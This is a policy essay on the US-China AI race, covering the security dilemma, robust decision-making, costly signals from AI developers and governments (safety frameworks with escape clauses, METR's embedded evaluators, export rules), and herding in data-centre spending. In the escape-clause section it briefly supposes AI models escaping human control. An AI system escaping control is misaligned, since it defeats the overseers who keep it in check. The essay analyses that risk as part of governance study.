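On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no company had made enough progress on safety to keep developing AI at full speed for much longer. Two days later Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters" (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

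Chinese statements mostly support the factual premise. After Amodei called for slower development, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", as Faisal reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026).

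However, Guo was responding to an essay that also argued that America should keep restricting China's access to chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese state newspaper called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was limiting China's computing power. A refusal to slow down on those terms is weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer that bound both sides equally. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but that America could get a mutual deal by threatening trade restrictions.

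Specialists on Chinese policy also doubt that Beijing's position is fixed. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer attributes the Foreign Ministry's reaction mainly to geopolitics and thinks it may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee that China's policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about AGI. If he is right, Beijing would lose less from slowing the race to AGI than Washington assumes, but might also find slowing it less urgent.

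China has already delayed its own companies for a goal it cared about. It requires tests before a model's public release, including thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and the model must answer at least 90% "correctly". Some companies at first waited months for approval, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The rules serve political control as well as safety, and they delay the release of models more than their development.

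There is good evidence that China will not slow down alone or while America protects its lead. Nobody has yet tested whether China would accept a mutual slowdown with inspections.

There are respectable arguments for the strategic premise. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, racing is the better response to a rival that will race regardless, however high the hazard. A mutual slowdown would require checks that nobody yet knows how to carry out, and Singer calls the science of verification "nascent". ChinaFile also describes critics of negotiation who say that Beijing has long dissembled in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls.

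But a country with a lead can slow down for a while without losing it. Suppose America is eight months ahead and works at half speed for six months while China keeps its pace. America loses three months and is still five ahead. If Chinese companies partly depend on American models, they would slow down too. American security agencies accuse them of using a technique called distillation to copy capabilities from Claude and GPT on a large scale. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and says many companies use the technique.

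This reply to Bessent depends on the size of the lead, which is disputed. Hajdari cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, whereas one of ChinaFile's contributors thinks the gap is widening. If the lead were only a month or two, Bessent would have a much stronger case against slowing down alone.

The claim that nothing else matters is harder to defend. Taken literally, it means that staying ahead would justify any risk of an AI disaster. In the game-theoretic model by Abraham and colleagues, racing makes most sense when the advantage of being first is larger than the risk of hurrying, so anyone using the model has to estimate both. Bessent himself acted as though other things mattered. Eight days after his remark, he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. By November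 he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release.

### The security dilemma

Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and declared that "whoever wins AI, wins", so a Chinese official could make the same argument as Bessent and say that China can't pause because the Americans won't.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

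Advanced AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work, but another ChinaFile contributor says reactions in China combined worry about the country's own defences with new urgency about building offensive tools. And if both governments believe that the first to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage, neither can feel safe letting the other get there first.

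Jervis's analysis also affects how officials should interpret their rival's behaviour. A frightened China and an ambitious one would both build chips and train large models, so America can't tell from these actions alone which kind of rival it faces. Reassurance would calm a frightened rival but give an ambitious one time to catch up. Small, reversible steps are therefore attractive, because America would lose little if China turned out to be ambitious. One example is the direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents that the two governments have agreed on. Abraham and colleagues note that states often escape security dilemmas by finding options beyond escalating or holding back. Shared testing methods could be one, especially if they helped each side to recognise when the other was working on defence.

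### Choosing a policy without agreeing on a date

Governments can also act without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND set out a method they had developed, called robust decision-making. They tested each policy against many possible futures, looked for the ones in which it failed badly, and favoured policies that did tolerably well in most futures. The usual approach is to agree on the most likely future and choose the best policy for it.

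The government could restrict the training of powerful models now, wait, or prepare by hiring testers, requiring companies to report incidents and passing emergency powers that take effect only if tests reveal a serious danger. The table gives each policy an invented total loss, which includes both the damage from AI and the benefits given up through regulation. A policy's regret is how much its loss exceeds that of the best policy for the same timeline.

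| Policy | Cost if AGI arrives within three years | Cost if AGI arrives later | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| Wait | 100 | 5 | 80 |
| Prepare | 35 | 12 | 15 |

In hindsight, some other policy always turns out better than preparing, but never by much. Preparing has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of AGI within three years is between about 10% and 72%, so ministers whose estimates differ within that range could still agree to prepare.

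The result depends on the government being able to use its emergency powers in time. Suppose officials are busy with something else when the warning comes, so the loss from preparing rises from 35 to 85 if AGI arrives early. Preparing then has the lowest average loss only if the chance of early AGI is between about 32% and 37%, and its largest regret rises to 65, which is higher than the largest regret for restricting now.

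Preparation can also become an excuse for putting off anything expensive. Amodei says that Anthropic and other safety advocates long focused on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and data on jobs. He now considers these too weak and wants mandatory testing, with the power to block dangerous models. A government that prefers to prepare can reduce both problems by specifying in law which test results would trigger the emergency powers and assigning one agency to check for them.

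## Signalling: what announcements, pledges and delays reveal

A government usually has to ask the company that built a model whether it is safe, and has to ask a rival country whether it would accept a slowdown. The company or the rival may have reasons not to answer honestly, so officials, investors and competitors also watch for actions that a dishonest company or country would be unlikely to take.

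### When a signal informs

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how such actions can work, using the example of an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant will be. He defined a signal as a visible characteristic that applicants can change with money or effort, such as their education, and an index as one they can't change, such as their age. Employers can learn from a signal only if less productive people need more money or effort to acquire it. If a degree took everyone the same money and effort, everyone would make the same choice about getting one.

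A signal separates the sincere from the insincere if only the sincere gain more from being believed than they lose by sending it. Suppose a regulator is more lenient with companies it considers cautious, and this leniency is worth 100 to a company. A three-month delay for safety tests costs a cautious company 60, because it would have run many of the tests anyway, and a reckless company 150, because it had planned to launch at once. The cautious company gains 40 by delaying and the reckless one would lose 50, so only the cautious one delays. A written pledge to put safety first costs either company 1, so both sign it and the regulator can't use it to tell them apart.

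The regulator can't tell the two companies apart if a delay costs them both the same, however high the cost. If it cost each of them 60, both would delay, and if it cost each of them 150, neither would. What each company stands to gain also matters. If the reckless company could use the regulator's trust to launch something worth 200 to it, it would also delay, even at a cost of 150.

Real signals rarely separate cautious companies from reckless ones completely. If half of all companies are cautious, and 90% of the cautious ones and 30% of the reckless ones delay, then a delay raises the chance that a company is cautious from 50% to 75%, leaving a 25% chance that it is reckless.

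Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and education adds nothing to anyone's output. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the others 0.5. If an employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.2 units and 1 to everyone else, only the more productive workers get educated, and they keep 1.4 after paying for it. Without signalling, everyone would have earned the average, 1.5. A delay for safety tests has an advantage over this kind of education because it may also make the model safer.

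### Talk, advertising and guarantees

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without any sacrifice, whether it is true or false. It can still inform the listener when both sides want the same thing. For example, two companies that want to report incidents in a common format can believe each other about which format they will use.

A promise to stop racing is harder to believe, even in an assurance game. A firm that intends to keep racing still gains if its rival stops, so it has good reason to make the same promise a sincere firm would.

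An advertisement about responsible AI costs a careless company about as much as a careful one, so it reveals little about which kind of company placed it. A car guarantee reveals more, because the maker of an unreliable car has to pay for more repairs. An AI developer could send a similar signal by accepting liability for the harm its models cause.

Concern for reputation can discourage companies from making false statements. Spence's job applicants needed costly signals partly because they looked for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies make public statements often, so people can catch false ones and trust the company less afterwards. But a company that expects AGI to give it a decisive lead has less reason to protect its reputation.

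### Four ways to pay

Researchers in international relations had long studied two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tied hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) argued that there are four, because the sender can incur the cost now or later, and that cost may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word. The table gives an AI example of each and the results of Quek's experiments, in which people rated how believable a threat was on a scale from 0 to 6.

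| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | Building a safety-testing laboratory | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Paying for yearly checks on chip use | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to release all test results | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
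| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving a deposit, returned after an audit | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The 1,707 participants, all American adults, read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and how much the threat cost X on a scale from 0 to 10. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable than a cost of 0 for every kind of cost except instalment costs, where the difference was not statistically significant. A cost of 2 made it more believable only when X could recover the cost. A small, unrecoverable cost may suggest that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a serious signal.

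These results warrant some caution. The threats with a cost of 0 were the same threat in different words, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10 for every kind of cost except reducible costs. Reducible costs may look so effective partly because their wording produced such a low rating at a cost of 0. The participants also had nothing at stake, and the experiments tested threats, whereas AI companies mostly make promises.

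*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016) reports earlier experiments in which people played both sides of a dispute. Senders who were given more reason to fight were more likely to pay to show it, as the theory predicts. But receivers were about as likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. A company or government could therefore make a sacrifice to prove its intentions and find that its rival hardly reacts.

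Politicians may respond more. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a country's resolve. The size of the effect depended on the members' foreign policy views, but not on their military or political experience.

People can also trust a costly signal too much. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Recipients were more likely to trust promises that took more effort, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. Signalling theory would predict this if the effort was equally tiresome for honest and dishonest senders.

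### Holding a model back

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples, now dated, include public commitments to test models (tied hands), large investments in testing facilities (sunk costs), tools that track how data centres use chips (instalment costs) and research into making models easier to interpret (reducible costs). Some of these meet the cost condition only if somebody checks. A careless company risks little by publicly committing to test its models if nobody asks for the results.

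CSET also discussed Anthropic's delay in releasing the first version of Claude. It classed the lost time as an instalment cost and saw the delay as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT had set off. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time. *The New York Times* reported that Altman reproached her for criticising OpenAI while praising a competitor, which he thought was dangerous when regulators were investigating the company.

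The delay was good evidence of Anthropic's priorities in 2022, but much weaker evidence two years later. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then pushing it with Claude 3 Opus and later models. A company can stop bearing an instalment cost, which is spread over time, and outsiders should then stop relying on the signal.

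Withholding a model can also advertise it. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, it also published a 244-page report on the model. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic described it as the most capable model it had developed. The lost sales suggest caution, but the announcement also promoted Anthropic's technology to investors and customers. A company that lacked the chips to serve a large model to millions of people might have done the same. Outsiders can therefore judge the sacrifice better if they know how much the company could have sold with the chips it had.

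### When an executive names a date

Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI, his preferred term for AGI, could arrive as early as 2026. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term. Statements like these reach several audiences. Investors may decide to buy shares before the price rises, and recruits may want to join before AGI is built. Rivals may conclude they need to hurry. Regulators may decide that rules are urgent, or that they should avoid slowing their own companies.

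*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) notes that people can interpret the same signal differently, and can read meaning into anything a company visibly does, even if it intended no message. For example, an executive may name an early date for AGI to attract engineers, but rivals will hear it too.

Some critics think these dates are mainly hype. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, describes "deep hype" as grand promises about a future so distant and vague that almost nobody can check them. Such promises can keep investors and the public excited for far longer than an ordinary product would. The paper also treats AGI as technically unproven, which was easier to argue in 2025 than after the progress of 2026.

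The term "deep hype" fits promises to transform civilisation better than it fits a forecast for 2027, because someone who gives a near date can soon be proved wrong, unless the definition of AGI changes first. There is also some evidence that executives believe what they say. Anthropic's survey found that its staff also expect rapid progress, and AI companies are spending enormous sums as if AGI were coming. However, executives who were only promoting AGI would also spend other people's money on chips.

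Several kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere AGI forecasts from hype. If executives believe their forecasts, we should expect them to give similar dates in private emails and public interviews, and to investors and regulators. We should also expect them to push their dates back when progress disappoints, even if they are trying to raise money, and to be willing to lose something if they are wrong.

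Suppose an executive says that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and bets $5 million on it at even odds. If he believes his forecast, he expects to gain $1 million. If he privately thinks the chance is 20%, he expects to lose $3 million. But if the forecast adds $50 million to the value of his shares, he still comes out ahead. Lying would become unprofitable only if he had to stake more than about $83 million. Someone else would need to decide whether AGI had arrived, and the bet would give him another reason to hurry.

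The prospectuses for OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales may offer a more practical test of whether executives believe their AGI forecasts. American law gives many company forecasts special protection from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings, so an executive who put an AGI date in a prospectus would take a bigger legal risk than one who gave the same date on a podcast. Omitting the date would reveal less, because a good lawyer would probably advise leaving it out even if the executive believed it.

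These tests could show that an executive believes a date, but he might still be wrong, or have talked himself into it.

### Safety rules with an escape clause

Most leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their models need. Some let the company relax its rules if rivals do less. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of that policy, from February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to withholding a potentially dangerous model if someone else has released one first. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.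 Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says the company's compliance may depend on whether others adopt similar rules.

One argument for these clauses is that a second dangerous model adds little danger once the first is available. That is roughly true of misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from one model gains little from another. It is much less true of accidents. If two models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, releasing both instead of one raises the risk of an escape from 10% to 19%.

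An escape clause also makes a framework less informative. In the earlier example, a delay cost a cautious company 60 and a reckless one 150, and being believed was worth 100. Suppose both promise to delay unless a rival releases an unsafe model first. If there are four rivals and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 59%. The expected cost of the promise to the reckless company then falls from 150 to about 61, which is less than the 100 it gains from being believed, so it benefits from making the promise too. The promise distinguishes the two companies only if the chance that a rival triggers the clause is below a third.

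A company's promise to hold back may be even less credible without an escape clause than with one, because a rival that will race regardless knows that the company would lose by stopping alone. In an assurance game, where each company prefers to hold back if the others do, a company would want to keep a promise to hold back for as long as its rivals do.

If a pledge allows a company to drop it when a rival moves ahead, much depends on who decides that this has happened. A company that decides for itself can drop the pledge whenever it likes. Using the exception dishonestly is harder if the company has to publish its evidence, as OpenAI's framework partly requires, and would be harder still if an outside evaluator had to agree.

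Companies can also rewrite the whole framework. Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think the new version broke its earlier commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Such criticism is a real deterrent to backing out, but it evidently wasn't strong enough to prevent the change. It also means other companies will need to offer stronger evidence that they mean their own promises.

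### Letting the evaluators in

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

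At that point the pledge was close to cheap talk. Carrying it out costs more, and could cost a dishonest company much more than an honest one. Suppose hosting evaluators costs any company 20 in staff time and the risk of leaks, and being trusted is again worth 100. If a company is hiding a serious problem, evaluators have a 50% chance of discovering it, and the company would lose 500 if the public found out. If evaluators can publish what they find, hosting them costs this company 270 on average, so only honest companies would invite them. If the company can suppress four out of five such findings, the average cost falls to 70, and dishonest companies would invite them too. On these figures, hosting evaluators helps outsiders identify honest companies only if a damaging finding has at least a 32% chance of becoming public.

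In October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive information. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators should not own shares in, or depend financially on, the companies they assess.

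The first results came out on 5 November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the cuts, and listed important evidence it could not discuss.

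A second document shows that METR can publish a conclusion its host might not like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In September, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any powers METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that professional rules would probably bar an accountant with similar ties to a company from auditing it.

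The pledge partly meets the cost condition. A company with a terrible secret would take a risk by inviting METR in, because METR can publish its conclusions, and those would do most of the damage. Throwing the evaluators out would also look suspicious, but narrowing their access a little each year would attract less attention. And because so much evidence is removed, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The signal would be stronger if Anthropic gave up, for several years, the right to end the arrangement, or if a law required the arrangement.

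Even a perfect evaluation by METR would reveal only whether Anthropic is hiding something, not whether the company would slow down if METR found a serious problem, since METR cannot force it to. Rivals might still find the evaluators useful, because in the race models a pause is easier to sustain when each side can quickly see what the other is doing.

### Restraint between states

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if other countries believed that AI was about to give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way on everything indefinitely. A country that feared for its survival might attack first. The United States could reduce this danger by convincing others that it would not use such an advantage to destroy them.

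Patell and Guest give two reasons why this is difficult. What America does now may not show how it would behave once nobody could stop it, because breaking a promise may then do it much less harm than it would today. America's intentions could also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

Sunk and instalment costs don't help much to distinguish a restrained America from an aggressive one. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 100 to a restrained America, while an aggressive America would gain that 100 plus another 900 from dominating its rivals later. The aggressive country would be even more willing to bear any fixed cost that the restrained one would accept. The signal therefore has to carry a larger penalty for a country that breaks its word. Public promises do this because breaking them angers voters and allies, but American voters might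 not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a country that powerful might not need allies.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that America would forfeit if it broke its promise. In the example, those assets would have to be worth more than 900. In reality nobody knows what world domination would be worth, and it is hard to see who could withhold the assets from a country that had achieved it.

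The most ambitious option is to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that cannot or will not design certain weapons. Developers don't yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. Other countries would also need to verify that America's known systems had these limits and that it had no secret systems without them. The limits would have to persist when AI systems helped build their successors, and even harmless-looking research might lead to a new weapon.

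America may not need to convince other countries completely that it won't use AI to destroy them. Suppose China would attack only if it saw more than a 20% chance of this happening. If it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would get it first and an 80% chance that America would then use it against China, the total is 24%. If diplomacy and a few imperfect safeguards reduced the last figure to 60%, the total would fall to 18%. Patell and Guest therefore recommend combining measures that would each be inadequate alone, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow.

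People seem to believe hostile signals more easily than friendly ones. Kim (2022) found in *Quick on the Draw* that when a country mobilised a small part of its army, Americans took this as credible evidence of hostility, but they did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. If Chinese officials react similarly, one hostile-looking step could undo several reassuring ones.

### The chip rule, seen from Beijing

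On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on "remote access to American super intelligence technology". Chinese companies had been training AI models on American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China now have 90 days to get an American licence. Officials will decide each case separately. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

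China's foreign ministry described US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors as economic coercion and an attempt to hold back the country's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry said the restrictions went against what the two presidents had agreed, called for a return to consultation, and threatened countermeasures if America insisted on them, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). These statements are also signals to Washington, the Chinese public and the countries that host the data centres, so they are limited evidence of what Chinese leaders privately think.

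A Chinese official could reasonably see the rule as defensive. The United States already restricted sales of these chips to China, and says it is closing a loophole. Case-by-case decisions can allow harmless uses, and small customers are exempt from at least part of the rule.

The same official could also find reasons to see an attack. America is restricting China's computing power in other countries' territory while its own companies continue at full speed. *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the threshold for some kinds of data-centre access at 12 million TPP, a measure of processing performance. That equals only about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra. A rule aimed only at the most dangerous training runs could have set a much higher limit. *China warns US of countermeasures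 over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the announcement also came at an awkward time, just days before Xi Jinping and Trump were due to meet.

The timing may mean less than it seems. The Treasury was leading the AI talks and the Commerce Department wrote the rule, so the two may not have coordinated. Chinese officials cannot easily tell whether such timing is a deliberate insult or a lack of coordination.

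China cannot tell from the rule itself whether America is defensive or aggressive, because either kind of America would want to close the loophole. How America applies the rule could reveal more. If officials approve licences for hospitals and ordinary businesses, and refuse them mainly for the largest training runs, that would support the defensive reading. An offer to relax the rule in return for inspections of both countries' data centres would support it more strongly, because an America seeking dominance would not want inspectors in its own. If officials refuse almost every application and make no offer, China will have good reason to believe that America is seeking dominance.

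## Herding: when companies, investors and governments follow one another

When a company commits $200 billion to data centres, its rivals, investors and governments will draw conclusions from it, whether or not the company meant to signal anything. If they then follow it against their own judgement, they are herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, count an investor as herding if she would have stayed out of an investment without knowing what others had decided, but invests because she learns that they have.

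The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what she would have done alone. When several AI companies raise their budgets in the same week, at least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Why a company spends more | What would change its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | It thinks its rivals have seen evidence that AI will pay | Learning that the rivals' evidence was weak |
| Reputational herding | Its chief executive would rather be wrong in company than wrong alone | A board that judged her reasoning, not her resemblance to others |
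| Common news | It saw the same good sales figures as its rivals | Worse sales figures |
| Race | Its rivals' new capacity will take its customers unless it builds too | Rivals building less |

Only cascades and reputational herding are herding in the sense used here. When companies respond to the same news, each would have acted the same way even if it couldn't see the others, and Bikhchandani and Sharma call the resulting pattern "spurious herding". In a race, a rival's spending changes what is profitable without changing anyone's opinion of AI. Devenow and Welch (1996) discuss bank runs as an example of this effect. A depositor who knows that her bank is sound should still try to withdraw her money if the other depositors are about to empty the bank.

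### A cascade, firm by firm

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can end up ignoring what they know. The economist Abhijit Banerjee showed this independently. This happens in an information cascade, where each person's best choice is to copy the people before her, whatever her own information suggests.

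Suppose AI data centres are equally likely to be a good or a bad investment, and each firm's private research gives the right answer 70% of the time. The firms decide one after another, and each can see earlier decisions but not the research behind them. A firm that finds the evidence evenly balanced follows its own research.

The first firm does what its research suggests. So does the second, because research that contradicts the first firm's choice leaves the odds even. The third firm can therefore work out what both of them found. Suppose both invested, but the third firm's own research is unfavourable. All three results are equally reliable, so the unfavourable one cancels one of the favourable ones, leaving a single favourable result and a 70% chance that investing is right. The third firm therefore invests, and would have done so whatever its research had found. The fourth firm knows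 this and learns nothing from the third firm's decision, so it faces the same choice and also invests, as does every firm after it.

The first two firms are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or about 15.5%. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the third firm is in the same position as the first. By the time ten firms have chosen, a cascade has started in about 99% of cases.

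An error rate of 15.5% is better than the 30% of a firm deciding alone, but 21 firms that shared their research and followed the majority would be wrong only 2.6% of the time. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, undecided firms toss a coin. This makes the second firm's choice less informative and raises the error rate of cascades to about 25%.

The order of the results also matters. Everyone invests if the first two are favourable, even if all the later ones are unfavourable, and nobody invests if the first two are unfavourable.

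The error rate goes back up to nearly 30% if everyone thinks the first firm's research is slightly more reliable than their own, because the second firm then defers to it immediately and the whole industry acts on one firm's research. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors could not simply follow their elders. An AI company's release committee could guard against deference by voting in the same order.

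### Why cascades break easily

After two firms have invested, the chance that investing is right, based on public evidence, is 84.5%. It is still 84.5% after a hundred have invested, because the last 98 decisions added no information. If somebody then publishes an unfavourable report that is as reliable as one firm's research, the chance falls to 70%. The next firm whose own research is unfavourable then sees a 50% chance that investing is right and stays out, which ends the cascade. If all hundred firms had invested based on their own research, one report would hardly have mattered.

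A race is sturdier. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note that when people conform because of payoffs or penalties, small shocks do not dislodge them, and the conformity often strengthens with time. Fragility can therefore help to distinguish a cascade from a race. Nvidia's share price behaved as a fragile consensus would in January 2025, when it plunged largely over a DeepSeek cost figure that had been public for a month. The big technology companies kept their data-centre plans and soon enlarged them, which looks more like a race, or like confidence in evidence of their own. (Some executives also argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, so the news was not clearly bad.)

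### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held one light and two dark. The experimenters secretly picked an urn. Six volunteers in turn each looked at one ball in private, put it back and announced which urn they thought it came from. They earned money if they were right. A ball's colour indicated the right urn two-thirds of the time, so the set-up closely matched the example with the firms.

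In 56 rounds of the main version of the experiment, the early guesses leaned far enough one way to start a cascade. A cascade formed in 41 of those rounds, and some of these cascades were wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues cite an experiment at the Chicago Board of Trade in which professional traders also followed other people's mistakes against their own information.

But people copy less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker's 2010 analysis of 13 such experiments found that the average player went against her own information only when the odds were better than two to one that it was wrong. A purely rational player would do so at anything better than even odds. The third firm in the example faces odds of seven to three, so a typical volunteer in its place would only just have followed the others.

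Cascades also need particular conditions, and AI spending meets only some of them. One condition is that firms choose between a few options. When they can choose any amount, a firm with bad news spends a little less than it otherwise would, and the others can see that. Technology companies set budgets to the nearest few billion dollars and revise them every quarter, so other firms can learn more from a budget than from a yes or no. (Banerjee's model produces cascades even with a continuous range of choices, but only because a choice that is nearly right earns nothing.) Another condition is that firms see each other's choices but not the results, whereas AI companies publish revenue and test scores.

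### Wrong together, wrong alone

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave a different reason to follow others. A manager may ignore what she knows in order to protect her reputation.

Suppose half of all chief executives are good judges of new technology. Good judges all see the same thing when they look at a market, and they are right 80% of the time. The rest are guessing. A board doesn't know which kind it has hired, and assumes that every chief executive acts on her own judgement. After her rival has decided, she decides too, and events prove her right or wrong. The board should then put these chances on her being a good judge:

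| Her decision | Same as her rival's | Different from her rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Following the rival looks better in both rows. Being wrong alone badly hurts the manager's reputation because good judges see the same thing. If she and her rival make the same mistake, they may both be good judges who had bad luck. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2015), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article, showed that managers will generally herd even if good judges don't see the same thing. A manager who wants to look like a good judge wants to be right, and her rival's choice is evidence about what is right. Forecasters with a reputation to protect face a similar temptation.

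Buntz (2026) applies this reasoning to AI spending in *The gunslinger's dilemma*. A chief executive who builds too much can say she followed the industry consensus, but one who builds too little may leave her company short of capacity, talent and customers, and have nobody to share the blame.

Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, and something other than fear of dismissal must be driving that spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the company's shareholder votes, so no board can dismiss him for being wrong alone. If fear for their jobs were the main reason executives spend, Meta should be the most restrained of the large companies.

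### The $730 billion question

Four companies account for much of the world's spending on AI data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks their capital expenditure, the money they spend on buildings and equipment. It came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year changed as follows, in billions of dollars:

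| Forecast made in | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Meta | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | over 140 (estimate) | 115–135 | over 640 |
| July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
| October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

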